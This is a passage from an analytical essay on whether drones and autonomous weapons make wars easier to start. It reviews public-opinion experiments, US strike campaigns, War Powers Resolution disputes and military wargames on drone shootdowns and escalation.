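Walsh and Schulzke checked some of these possibilities in the Yemen experiment. Respondents expected more American casualties if the United States used ground troops than if it used drones or aircraft. They expected roughly the same chance of success and the same risk to civilians from all three, so differences in those two expectations cannot explain why people preferred drones. But Walsh and Schulzke did not ask how dangerous the enemy seemed or how long the fighting would last.

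The drone story also stated that no American personnel would be in danger, while the paratrooper story did not mention danger. Walsh and Schulzke point out that people also preferred drones when they compared pairs of attacks described without any mention of risk to soldiers. The extra sentence is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect. A cleaner test would keep the enemy, the place and the length of the operation the same in every version and change only the risk to soldiers.

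### Drones matter more when the cause is weaker

People may accept deaths among their own soldiers for some purposes but not others. To test this, Walsh and Schulzke gave about 3,700 people one of twelve stories each. The stories combined the same three methods of attack with four aims for the United States: to strike al-Qaeda, stop Yemen from attacking oil tankers, save a friendly Yemeni government from rebels, or stop Yemen's army from massacring minorities.

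Respondents supported using drones more than ground troops for all four aims. Approval was 15 to 20 percentage points lower when the story described ground troops instead of drones, except for the attack on al-Qaeda, where the gap was about half as large. Respondents also considered terrorism the most important of the four problems, and they supported a ground attack on al-Qaeda more than a drone strike for any other purpose.

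This is some of the best evidence that robots could lower the threshold for war. Drones added more support when the cause seemed less important, because people were already fairly willing to risk soldiers for a cause they thought was important enough. Drones could therefore help a leader most with optional wars that the risk of casualties might otherwise prevent.

The sample was young and leaned Democratic, so the percentages do not describe the whole country. Roughly 20% to 40% of respondents, depending on the strike's aim, still opposed a drone strike that would put no American in danger.

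### When there is another way

Some critics of drones describe the problem as moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when somebody else will bear the consequences. A public that loses no soldiers might support an attack even when there is a good alternative. Walsh and Schulzke tested this on 1,241 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. Respondents read a story in which the United States planned to attack insurgents threatening a bridge held by Iraqi soldiers. Depending on the version, the attack would use drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops. Half the respondents read that alternatives to an American attack were likely to work, and the other half read that they were unlikely to.

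Good alternatives reduced support for all three kinds of attack by between 10 and 20 percentage points, and the drop was almost as large for drones as for ground troops. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones do not create a moral hazard, at least in public opinion.

The experiment shows only that drones do not make people indifferent to the alternatives. Robots could still lower the threshold for war by raising support by a similar amount whether the alternatives were good or bad. Drones might also weaken the effect of good alternatives without removing it, and the experiment was too small to rule that out. On the scale Walsh and Schulzke used for their analysis, good alternatives reduced support by 0.67 for drones and 0.79 for ground troops, a difference of 0.12 with a margin of error of about 0.55.

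The alternatives in the story, dropping weapons to the Iraqi soldiers or flying in more Iraqi soldiers, were also military. Respondents were choosing who would fight in a war that had already begun, so their answers provide little evidence about whether drones make people less patient with diplomacy.

### Promises of accuracy

The public may also support drones because it believes they kill fewer civilians. In 2013, Walsh and Schulzke asked people about a planned attack on insurgents hiding near civilian homes in Pakistan. Some read about accurate missiles from drones, and others read about equally accurate missiles from crewed aircraft. Both groups were told that 3% of the people killed in recent strikes had been civilians. Two other groups read about less accurate bombs and were told that the figure was 35% or 50%.

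On a scale from 1 (strong approval) to 4 (strong disapproval), the average rating was 2.4 for accurate drones, 2.3 for accurate crewed aircraft, and 3.0 and 3.1 for the less accurate bombs. The promise of accuracy greatly increased support, but removing the pilot made no clear difference. In the crewed-aircraft story, the insurgents could not shoot at the planes, so readers had little reason to fear for the crew.

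Walsh and Schulzke then told all participants that the attack had killed the insurgents and some civilians. Satisfaction fell by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale among those who had expected accurate missiles, and barely changed among those who had expected inaccurate bombs. A government that promises accurate strikes may therefore gain support at first but lose some of it if the public later learns that civilians died.

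In a related experiment that described drone strikes in Yemen, people were less supportive when officials could not be sure that everyone they killed would be an insurgent. This uncertainty affected support more than whether the insurgents had targeted the United States or only Yemen. So concern for foreign civilians can limit public support even when no American soldiers are in danger.

### Whether autonomy changes the answer

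All the weapons in these experiments had human operators. An autonomous weapon would protect soldiers just as well, but Walsh and Schulzke expected it to be much less popular, which would offset some of the political benefit. Later researchers have mostly asked whether people would accept such a weapon, rather than whether they would support a war. The answers can differ, because a person can prefer a remotely piloted drone to an autonomous one and still oppose a war fought with either.

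*Algorithmic Aversion?*, a study by Ondřej Rosendorf and co-authors, cites polls in which about 55% of Americans, and about 61% of people across a number of countries, opposed autonomous weapons. To find out how firm this opposition is, the researchers gave 999 Americans a story about a military commander fighting insurgents with United Nations approval. The commander could send a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one, and respondents said which they preferred. Different versions varied the risk that each drone would attack the wrong target, and whether the military leadership explicitly accepted responsibility for civilian deaths.

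Most people started out averse to the autonomous drone, but support shifted rapidly towards it when its risk of misidentifying targets was even slightly lower. Telling people that commanders would take responsibility had no clear effect. The study found only limited evidence that people opposed the weapon because they thought being killed by a machine violates human dignity. Much of the opposition therefore seems to depend on the belief that autonomous weapons make more mistakes. It could weaken if the weapons became more accurate, or if governments persuaded people that they had.

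Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, extended this work to the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected opinion similarly in all four countries. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. Support did not depend significantly on whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

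That last result shows why support for a weapon and support for a war should be measured separately. Walsh and Schulzke's respondents were much more willing to attack al-Qaeda than to stop Yemen from threatening oil tankers. The enemy's identity may therefore affect whether people want to fight but have little effect on which weapons they will accept. The two studies used different stories and samples, so this comparison is only suggestive.

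Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, studied trust and blame as well as support for force. In three experiments on a representative sample of Americans, they varied how much of the work a machine did instead of a human. This had little effect on how reliable people thought the system was, which is surprising if fear of errors explains the opposition to autonomous weapons. That fear could still explain it if people worry about errors mainly when a story draws attention to them.

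Zwald and colleagues also found that the more autonomous the machine was, the less people blamed its human operator for a mistake that killed civilians. This could make autonomous weapons politically safer for a government, but only if the blame disappears. People might instead blame the commander who sent the machine or the president who approved its use, which would matter more to a leader deciding whether to go to war than how much blame the operator receives.

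The broadest evidence comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), which reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany, Taiwan and the United States. The survey covered six lethal and non-lethal military uses of AI, ranging from giving advice to acting without human control. Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as the machine's autonomy increased. Lethal force without human control was the least popular use in every country.

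People who saw AI as beneficial were the most likely to support its military uses, and people who generally favoured military force were also more supportive. The study was not an experiment, so it cannot show what caused these attitudes. People already willing to use force may simply want the military to have better tools. Contrary to their expectations, Jungherr and colleagues also found that people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military uses. They suggest that some respondents may consider military AI dangerous but necessary.

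### What the answers say about leaders' decisions

A modest change in public opinion matters most when the public is almost evenly divided. Suppose 45% of people would support an attack by ground troops. If drones had the effect that Walsh and Schulzke found in their representative sample, about 53% would support the same attack by drones. If 65% supported the ground attack, drones would raise support to about 72%, but the leader would have had a majority without them. Walsh and Schulzke give the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an example. More than 70% of Americans favoured it, so President George W. Bush did not need drones to win public support.

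Leaders can also ignore public opinion for a time, since the next election may be years away and they may expect a quick victory to win over the doubters. They can make a war more popular by presenting it differently, for example by describing an attack on a foreign government as a fight against terrorism. The invented stories left out most of this politics. They gave people a clear aim and a specific plan, with no opposition politicians arguing against it.

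For these reasons, the experiments may overstate how much drones affect leaders' decisions. But they may also understate it, because their stories described attacks that had not yet happened, while much of the older research on casualties concerns wars already under way. Walsh and Schulzke report John Mueller's finding that support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell sharply after the first losses and then more slowly. Drones might preserve support during a war by preventing those losses, and an experiment about a planned attack cannot measure that effect. A leader who expected that effect could be more willing to start a long campaign.

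Walsh and Schulzke review research suggesting that American policymakers underestimate the public's willingness to accept military deaths. If so, drones could change leaders' decisions more than they change public opinion, because they would remove a political danger that leaders exaggerate. An experiment on ordinary citizens cannot detect this effect, so researchers would have to put similar choices to officials or study what governments did after they acquired armed drones.

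## What states with armed drones have done

Governments have used armed drones for more than twenty years. Having them might lead a state to attack more often in conflicts it has already joined, to begin small interventions in countries it would otherwise have left alone, or to start more wars, meaning sustained fighting between large forces. Most of the available figures are counts of strikes, which can rise sharply without any additional wars.

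### American strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia

The United States has the longest record of using armed drones. It has used them against al-Qaeda, the Taliban and allied groups in several countries where it had not declared war. In Pakistan, President George W. Bush authorised 48 drone strikes, President Barack Obama 353 and President Donald Trump 13, according to figures from the think tank New America in *Quietly, Pakistan Wages a Deadly Drone Campaign Inside Its Own Borders* (2025). The campaign peaked in 2010 and was already small by 2015, according to New America's *The Drones in Pakistan Are Silent* (2018).

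| Country | Period | American strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 2010 | 122 |
| Pakistan | 2015 and 2016 together | 13 |
| Pakistan | Since mid-2018 | None recorded |
| Yemen | 2017 | 131 |
| Yemen | 2018, to July | 31 |
| Somalia | 2016 | 13 |
| Somalia | 2018 | 47 |
| Somalia | 2025 | 124 |
| Somalia | 2026, to 3 December | 106 |

The Yemen figures come from Long War Journal's *US counterterrorism strikes tempo remains high in Somalia and Yemen* (2018), and the earlier Somali figures come from New America's count, as reported by Defense One (2019). DeCamp's *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026) gives a total of 124 strikes for 2025, more than under Bush, Obama and Biden combined. The latest figure is the number the US military has acknowledged, as reported in DeCamp's *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026).

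All these counts are approximate. The earlier Somali totals include ground raids, and the later ones cover air strikes in general, so neither counts only drone attacks. Figures from the same organisation can also differ. Just Security's *New American Foundation (NAF) Data* (2016) reproduces a table of New America's data from June 2016, which shows 101 strikes in 2010 for Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia combined. New America later put the number for Pakistan alone at 122.

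Despite these problems, the broad pattern is clear enough. The United States had armed drones throughout the period, yet its strikes in Pakistan fell almost to nothing while those in Yemen and Somalia rose. Drones made frequent strikes possible, but presidents and their officials decided whether to carry them out. In 2017 the Pentagon lowered the threshold for drone strikes, moved approval from the White House to lower levels of command, and required less certainty that civilians would be safe, according to Semafor's *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*. After returning to office in 2025, Trump again lifted restrictions on strikes outside declared combat zones, and the campaign in Somalia grew to its largest size.

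### What the United States would have done without drones

A drone strike added a use of force if the state would otherwise have done nothing, but changed only the method if the state would otherwise have sent commandos or a crewed jet.

According to data from Just Security, 489 of the 514 US strikes in the three countries between 2009 and June 2016 used drones. This shows that officials preferred drones when they had a choice, but not how many of those strikes they would have ordered if they had not had drones.

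Somalia offers some evidence that drones replaced riskier operations. American forces carried out a number of ground raids there, whereas operations in Yemen and Pakistan were mostly limited to drone strikes, according to New America research quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Somalia's Endless War* (2026). The United States was already sending soldiers into Somalia and might have sent them more often without drones.

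That is much harder to believe about Pakistan. To attack a handful of important targets, a president might have accepted the risks of the alternatives Asaro described, but surely not 122 times in a year. For most of the strikes in Pakistan, the most likely alternative was therefore not to attack.

Presidents could attack from a safe distance before they had armed drones. In 1998, after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies, President Bill Clinton ordered cruise missile strikes on Afghanistan and Sudan without endangering a pilot. But cruise missiles are poor weapons for hunting individuals, because they cannot circle for hours until the right person appears. Drones allowed presidents to attack week after week, which turned occasional retaliation into a continuing campaign.

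Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, objects that critics of drones confuse targeted killing with the tool used for it. He compares banning drones because of targeted killing to banning aeroplanes in the early twentieth century because someone might use them for assassination. He is right that a state can kill a chosen enemy by other means, but the tools it has affect how often it tries, and drones probably had a large effect in Pakistan.

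The American campaigns are good evidence that drones led to more strikes, but weaker evidence that drones led to more small interventions, because the United States had reasons to act in all three countries and could have done so without drones. None of the campaigns became an American war against the state where the strikes took place.

### Libya and the meaning of "hostilities"

The low risk of an operation can also weaken the legal limits on a leader. The War Powers Resolution, which the US Congress passed in 1973, requires a president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into "hostilities", a term the law does not define. The president must then withdraw them within 60 days unless Congress authorises the operation.

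In March 2011 the United States and its allies began bombing Libya to protect civilians from the forces of its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi. American forces moved into a supporting role under NATO on 4 April. The War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit passed on 20 May without authorisation from Congress, and the operation continued. The State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, defended its continuation before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in June.

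Koh (2011), in *Libya and War Powers*, gave four reasons why the operation did not amount to "hostilities":

1. The mission was limited, with American forces supporting a NATO operation that the United Nations Security Council had authorised.
2. American forces faced little danger. They had suffered no casualties and were not exchanging fire with the enemy.
3. The operation was unlikely to escalate, partly because there were no American ground troops.
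4. The military means were limited. Most of the American contribution was refuelling and intelligence, and its own strikes were confined to air defences and to attacks by Predator drones on particular targets.

Koh stressed that his conclusion might have been different if any one of the four had been missing. Still, at least two of them were about keeping Americans safe. Senator John Kerry, who chaired the committee, had made the same point a few days earlier when he said, "No American is being shot at."

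Koh's written replies to senators show the role of risk even more clearly. In *Questions for the Record Submitted to Legal Adviser Harold Hongju Koh* (2011), he accepted that the United States was in an "armed conflict" in Libya under international law. He denied that it was engaged in "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution, because that depended particularly on "the expected dangers that confront U.S. forces". On his reading, the bombing was subject to the laws of war that protected Libyans, but not to the resolution's limits on the president.

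Koh also argued that the Congress of 1973 was mainly concerned with the safety of American forces and the danger of a president trapping them in a long war. If he was right, the limits in the War Powers Resolution depend on the risk to American soldiers, and any technology that keeps them out of danger will loosen those limits without Congress amending the law. But Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration's Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution* points out that Congress was also reacting to President Richard Nixon's bombing of Cambodia. Legislators angry about an air campaign probably did not mean to exempt air strikes.

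Libya is a strong case of low risk to Americans weakening a legal check, but drones were only part of the cause. Crewed aircraft flew many of the missions, and Americans were safe mainly because the enemy was weak and allies carried out most of the strikes.

The 60-day limit governs how long a president may continue an operation, so Koh's argument about "hostilities" came too late to affect the decision to start. In a related argument that did apply to that decision, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded in April 2011 that the planned operation was too limited in "nature, scope, and duration" to be a "war" that needed approval from Congress in advance. Drones help keep an operation small, which makes it easier for a president to begin it without that approval.

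Earlier presidents also avoided the 60-day limit, even when operations were dangerous. Koh's own examples include Lebanon and Grenada in 1983 and Somalia in 1993. Nearly twenty Americans died in Grenada and more than two dozen in Somalia, and neither administration accepted that the limit applied. Low risk gave Obama a more respectable argument for doing the same.

The Office of Legal Counsel disagreed with the position on "hostilities" that the administration finally adopted. With support from both parties, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved a text stating that the operations in Libya were hostilities. The text specifically included strikes by unmanned aircraft.

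### The boat strikes of 2025

The Trump administration later made a simpler version of the argument. On 2 September 2025 it began attacking boats that it accused of smuggling drugs, first in the Caribbean and later also in the Pacific. By 2 November, it had carried out 15 strikes and killed 65 people. It had reported the first strike to Congress on 4 September, so the 60 days were about to run out.

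A senior official then told the press that the War Powers Resolution applied only to "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way", the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements* reported. The official said the operation did not "rise to the level of 'hostilities'" because most of the strikes were carried out by unmanned aircraft, which took off from ships too far away for anyone on the boats to hit.

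Koh had relied on four conditions, including a supporting role and a United Nations mandate. The boat strikes had neither, so the argument rested almost entirely on the safety of American personnel. Under this reading of the law, a president could attack people indefinitely without asking Congress, as long as they could not shoot back.

Past practice doesn't support that reading very well. Just Security lists several attacks from a distance that presidents reported as hostilities, including Clinton's cruise missile strikes in 1998, strikes on radar sites in Yemen in 2016 and strikes on the Syrian government in 2017 and 2018. The Trump administration reported its first boat strike in the same way and changed its interpretation only as the deadline approached, which suggests that it was looking for a reason to continue and used drones as that reason.

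Congress could have overruled the administration, but the Senate rejected a resolution to stop the strikes. The safety of American forces may have made that vote easier for some senators, but party loyalty and hostility to drug smugglers could also explain it.

The boat strikes are better evidence about small interventions than about wars. The argument works when the targets are people in small boats, but it would fail if the target were a state with missiles that could reach American ships and bases.

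Most of the earlier drone campaigns did not depend on this argument. Koh told the senators that Congress had already approved the use of force against al-Qaeda in 2001, and that this approval covered drone strikes. In 2016 Obama worried about such broad authorisations. He foresaw a president fighting "perpetual wars all over the world, and a lot of them covert", as Kreps quotes him in a lecture on drones. The danger he described came from a permissive law combined with an inattentive Congress and a weapon that gave the public little reason to pay attention.

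### Whether states that acquire drones fight more

The United States is unusual because it has bases across the world and many of its enemies cannot shoot down its aircraft. Evidence from other countries is needed to tell whether acquiring drones generally makes states more willing to use force.

In *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* (2016), Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann assessed the likely effects of drones in six settings, including counterterrorism, crises between states and the repression of domestic opponents. They expected states to keep using drones against terrorists and rebels. They expected much less change between states, because air defences could destroy the drones of that time.

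They also saw a way for drones to help keep the peace. Matthew Fuhrmann explained in CISAC's *Drones unlikely to change balance of power between countries, scholar finds* that a state able to watch a disputed border has less reason to fear a surprise attack. Fearon's model would predict this benefit if drones reduced private information. But the benefit comes from the cameras, so a state can have it without arming the aircraft.

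Al Majalla's *Drones Are Destabilizing Global Politics* argues instead that armed drones make conflict between states cheap and tempting. It cites the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh, Syria and Ukraine, in which drones played a large and perhaps decisive part. These wars show that Horowitz and colleagues underestimated how useful drones would be on a battlefield, but not that drones caused the wars.

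The number of states using drones rose from 16 in 2018 to 40 in 2023, and the number of armed groups launching drone attacks rose from six to 91, according to data cited by Lawfare. Lawfare argues that cheap commercial drones may make civil wars more likely and longer. The totals alone cannot confirm this, because a rebel group that starts using drones counts as a new user even if it has already been fighting for years.

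A deeper difficulty is that states expecting a fight have more reason to buy drones. Suppose 40 of 200 states face a serious dispute. Half of those 40 will go to war whatever weapons they own, as will 5% of the other 160. Suppose also that 30 of the states with a serious dispute buy drones, but only 20 of the others do.

In this example, 16 of the 50 states with drones will go to war (32%), as will 12 of the 150 without them (8%). States with drones are four times as likely to fight, even though drones have no effect on any state's decision.

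States have often used armed drones in existing conflicts. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2020), in *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, describe Turkey using them against the Kurdistan Workers' Party, Nigeria against Boko Haram and Iraq against Islamic State. All three governments were fighting these groups before they used armed drones, so the drones did not start the conflicts, though they may have led to more strikes.

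In her Duke University master's thesis, *The Small-State Drone Advantage*, Hung (2024) used data on pairs of countries in each year from 2000 to 2020 to test whether a pair was more likely to have a crisis when a small state had drones. Crises included threats and shows of force as well as fighting. She adjusted for wealth, military capability, type of government and alliances.

Hung found no clear effect. A crisis occurred in about 4% of the cases without drones. After the adjustments, each state with drones in a pair raised the chance by an estimated 0.9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points. This result is consistent with drones more than doubling the risk or nearly eliminating it. A comparison without the adjustments was more precise, but still did not rule out an increase of about half.

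Purchase dates are hard to find, so Hung treated a state as having drones from the year it first used them in an attack. This adds to the uncertainty, because a country that bought drones and stayed at peace would count as having none. Her outcome measure also counts both the crises a state starts and those its rivals start. If drones made some small states more aggressive and protected others from attack, as she suggests, the two effects could cancel out.

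Hung did find that pairs of states in which one had drones were about 25 percentage points less likely to have a formal alliance. She suggests that drones make small states less dependent on allies. But states on bad terms with their neighbours may also be more likely to buy drones, which would be a similar selection problem.

Other comparisons between countries often measure outcomes other than how often countries use force. *Do armed drones counter terrorism or are they counterproductive*, for example, covers 18 countries with armed drones and measures how much terrorism they suffer.

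Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, says drones encourage states "to do things they wouldn't otherwise do" because they reduce the casualties, political damage and expense of acting, according to the MIT Security Studies Program's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. But he argues in his 2025 book that drone operations are less likely to grow into wider conflicts than similar operations with crewed aircraft, according to New Books Network's *The Remote Revolution*. If he is right, drones make small clashes more common but each one less likely to escalate. Whether the number of wars rises depends on which effect is larger, and on what happens when someone shoots a drone down.

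A better statistical test would use a change in supply that buyers did not control. China's entry into the export market gave many countries access to armed drones for the first time. Researchers could compare all the countries China was willing to sell to, whether or not they bought drones, with similar countries it would not sell to, before and after the exports began. They would also need to count strikes, interventions and wars separately, since a single measure of "conflict" could hide a large effect on one of them.

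### Azerbaijan's war of 2020

If drones have made any state more willing to start a war with another, Azerbaijan is a good candidate. It had lost control of Nagorno-Karabakh, a largely Armenian region within its recognised borders, in a war that ended in 1994. Skirmishes continued for years, and in September 2020, after acquiring a range of armed drones, Azerbaijan launched an offensive. Hung treats the war as an example of drones having this effect on a small state.

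The war lasted six weeks and killed about 7,000 soldiers and civilians, a heavy toll for a small region. Given that toll, Azerbaijan more likely started the war because drones had improved its chances of winning than because they had made it painless.

By Fearon's reasoning, that alone should have led to a better deal for Azerbaijan, not war. But Armenia had won the previous war and may have underestimated what the new weapons could do. If so, drones helped cause the war by changing who would win and how well each side could predict the outcome. The argument about soldiers' lives would do little to explain it. Azerbaijan also had an old grievance and might eventually have attacked with other weapons.

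### Ukraine

The heavy losses on both sides in Ukraine show that fighting with machines does not necessarily save soldiers' lives. Drones protect their operators, but they make it extremely dangerous to move near the front, where soldiers still have to hold ground.

The war in Ukraine offers less evidence on whether drones make leaders readier to start a war. Russia invaded in February 2022 with a large conventional army, and many people expected a swift campaign. The huge drone forces came later. Hung reports that Ukraine had only seven domestic drone manufacturers before the war and at least eighty by early 2024. Ukraine already had armed Turkish drones, but they did not deter the invasion. They were useful in the first weeks, until Russia learned to shoot many of them down. Ukraine then came to depend on smaller, cheaper aircraft.

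Drones may have had more influence on how long the war has lasted. Hung credits them with helping Ukraine resist a much larger army. Machines that hold part of the front line also make it easier to keep fighting when infantry are scarce, which lets Ukraine defend itself for longer. They could also help an aggressor continue a war it would otherwise have to abandon, so robots might make wars harder to end even if they did not make them easier to start.

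In Ukraine, drones have allowed a weaker country to make an invasion very expensive, which ought to discourage leaders from attempting one. But drones have also allowed both sides to strike targets far behind the front at low cost, and a leader with no intention of sending an army might be tempted to launch such strikes.

### Iran

The United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 without authorisation from Congress. It had one of the world's most advanced drone forces, but there is no firm public evidence that unmanned or AI-enabled systems made it easier to decide to attack. There are reports about software that helped to select targets, but they concern how the war was fought after that decision.

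Thirteen US service members died and hundreds were injured in the Iran war, according to Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026), so it is a poor example of a risk-free war. Trump may have expected fewer losses, but the war shows at least that a president can start a major conflict in which Americans are likely to be within reach of the enemy's weapons.

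The White House had used the safety of American forces to get around the law when it struck boats in the Caribbean. It could not do so in the war with Iran, because soldiers were dying, so it found another way. It told Congress on 1 May that "hostilities" had begun on 28 February, but claimed that they had ended with a ceasefire on 7 April and that the 60-day limit therefore no longer applied. Just Security rejects this, partly because the US Navy continued to blockade Iran and fired on an Iranian ship after the ceasefire.

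## What happens when robots are attacked or act by mistake

The campaigns and wars described so far began when a leader decided to attack. A war can also grow out of an incident that wasn't meant to start one, such as the loss of a patrol aircraft near a disputed border. Armed forces increasingly send drones on such patrols.

When a state loses a drone, no crew dies, so its leaders can choose not to retaliate. But for the same reason, states are more willing to send drones where they would not risk a crew, and their rivals are more willing to shoot at them. If the drones can also fire without waiting for a person's approval, the fighting may spread before any leader hears of it.

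*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of unintended escalation. In accidental escalation, a state does something it never meant to do, because of a malfunction, a human error or poor control over its own forces. For example, a drone could fire on a fishing boat because its software mistakes the boat for a warship. In inadvertent escalation, a state acts on purpose but does not realise that it has crossed a line its opponent cares about. This might happen if a commander shoots down a drone, wrongly assuming that its owner will not mind.

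### Wargames about a drone and a crewed aircraft

In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed across its border, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia responded with air strikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Russia may have reacted more strongly because the jet had a crew, but it may also have been less patient because this was the second incident.

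*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams, each playing a group of American military planners. In the scenario, the United States was supporting an invented ally, Dakastan, in a territorial dispute with its neighbour, Katunia. A Katunian missile shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastan's airspace, and the wreckage fell in Katunia. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died. The scenario was otherwise the same for every team. Each team had 30 minutes to write a plan for its commander.

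| What the teams proposed or discussed | Lost a drone (4 teams) | Lost a crewed aircraft (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes on Katunia | 0 | 3 |
| Sending forces to the crash site | 1 ("if easy") | 2 |
| A wish to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |
| Fear of unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Fear of looking weak | 3 | 2 |

Seven teams is a very small sample, but the three that proposed strikes were exactly the three that lost a crew. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the chance of these two groups of three matching exactly would have been 1 in 35.

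The players' conversations help explain the result. Players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." After the loss of a crew, an army colonel said, "The gloves are off." Even so, the teams that had lost aircrew tried to limit the damage. One chose to strike a single missile site rather than the whole air defence network, and another picked aircraft hangars where few people were likely to be.

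The teams that had lost a drone still responded. One sent a show of force towards the disputed region. Another threatened economic sanctions, promised to use force after any further attack, and planned to have fighter jets escort future drones. The escorts would have put pilots back within range of the missiles that had just destroyed a drone, so a calm response to the first incident could make a second one more dangerous.

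Unlike the drone, the crewed aircraft had people in it, and those people died. Lin-Greenberg separated these two differences in a survey experiment on 158 American officers, who chose a response from a five-step scale from no action to a limited air strike. They favoured harsher responses when the enemy had shot down a crewed aircraft, even if the pilot had been rescued. So officers seem to regard an attack on people as worse than an attack on a machine, whether or not anyone dies.

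The Predator also cost only about $4 million, compared with $17 million for the MC-12, and one player called it "a mostly disposable asset". A country with only a few drones might be more concerned about losing one. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could also provoke a harsher response. The players were military planners rather than politicians, and they faced no opposing team that could exploit their restraint.

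### The American drone that Iran shot down

In June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy version of the Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone, with a surface-to-air missile, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why Trump Called Off a US Military Strike on Iran*. The aircraft cost about $130 million. The United States said it was over international waters, while Iran said it was in Iranian airspace.

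According to a White House transcript, President Trump told reporters the next day that the United States had "nobody in the drone" and that a person on board would have made "a big, big difference". He also doubted that Iran's leaders had intended the attack, and guessed that somebody "loose and stupid" had ordered it.

His senior military advisers nevertheless settled on a plan to strike three sites in Iran. According to *‘How Many People Will Be Killed?’* (Lemire, Mascaro and Riechmann, 2019), when officers came for his final approval, Trump asked how many people would die. They told him 150, and he decided this was not proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He later said no planes had yet taken off, which contradicted earlier reports, according to DW's *Trump called off Iran strikes over potential death toll* (2019). The United States carried out a cyberattack instead.

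The restraint was less automatic than in Lin-Greenberg's wargames, where no team that had lost a drone proposed a strike. Trump had other reasons to hold back. He had long opposed another war in the Middle East, Democrats in Congress had urged caution that afternoon, and the television host Tucker Carlson was privately advising him against an attack. These reasons would still have applied if Iran had killed a crew, but he would have found it much harder to call 150 Iranian deaths disproportionate.

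Iran said it had chosen not to shoot down an American P-8 patrol plane flying near the drone with 35 people aboard, according to WOAI (2019). If that is true, the drone made the crisis milder once it began, but may also have caused it. Iranian commanders had a target they could destroy without killing anyone, and they might not have fired at all if the P-8 had been alone.

### Sending, shooting and retaliating

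An incident like this requires one state to send an aircraft and another to shoot it down, and it becomes more serious if the first state retaliates. *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* reports a 2016 survey by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that asked people about all three decisions. Respondents imagined that their country or a close ally was in a territorial dispute. Half read about drones and half about crewed aircraft. The table shows the approximate share of 259 Americans, recruited through Mechanical Turk, who approved of each action.

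| Proposed action (% approving) | Drone | Crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Send the aircraft, with a 50% chance of losing it | 52 | 42 |
| Shoot down the other country's aircraft | 72 | 45 |
| After losing an aircraft, shoot down the next one the rival sends | 23 | 64 |

The commentary describes the gap on shooting down aircraft as much smaller than the gap on sending them, but the figures show the opposite. Respondents were far more willing to destroy someone else's drone than to kill a pilot. In the retaliation question, the next aircraft might have a crew, so almost a quarter of respondents were willing to risk killing a pilot in response to an attack on a machine.

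A rough calculation shows how these effects might combine. If each percentage were the chance that a government would take that step, a state would send a drone and lose it 37% of the time (0.52 × 0.72), about twice the 19% for a crewed aircraft (0.42 × 0.45). Multiplying by the chance of retaliation gives 9% for drones and 12% for crewed aircraft. Drones would still lead to slightly less retaliation overall, but this advantage would disappear if states flew them one and a half times as often as the survey implies. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that if drones are cheap enough to send constantly, total retaliation could be just as high even when states respond more calmly to each incident.

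CNAS also surveyed 656 people with an interest in defence, whom it treated as experts. Almost half had served in the armed forces, and 46% had worked with drones. Their answers leaned the same way as the public's on all three questions. Their answers on retaliation were very close to the American public's, but whether an aircraft was a drone or crewed made less difference to their willingness to send it.

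Among 263 Indian respondents, the type of aircraft clearly affected only the decision to send it. They were much more willing than Americans to retaliate for a lost drone. CNAS suggests that people used to clashes in Kashmir may find such incidents less shocking. Across the samples, people with military service were more willing than others to retaliate when the loss was only a drone. People may therefore show less restraint over a lost machine in countries with an active border dispute, where such incidents are most likely.

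Another wargame run by Lin-Greenberg supports the worry about shooting, showing that leaders who expect no retaliation may be more willing to bring down a rival's drones. In his 2025 book, he writes that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", as Space Daily reports. States gain a way to hurt each other that is more serious than a protest but less serious than killing someone. They can stop there, but they can also use it as a step towards more serious action.

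### RAND's war between machines

RAND, an American research institute, explored that second possibility in a wargame for its 2020 report, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. Players represented China, the United States and American allies in a future where all had many autonomous systems. Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation has published an account of the moves.

The crisis began when China declared that it would impose its will on the region. Japan and the United States held naval exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched. China's decision-support AI then directed one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not understand the purpose of this, and the blockade failed.

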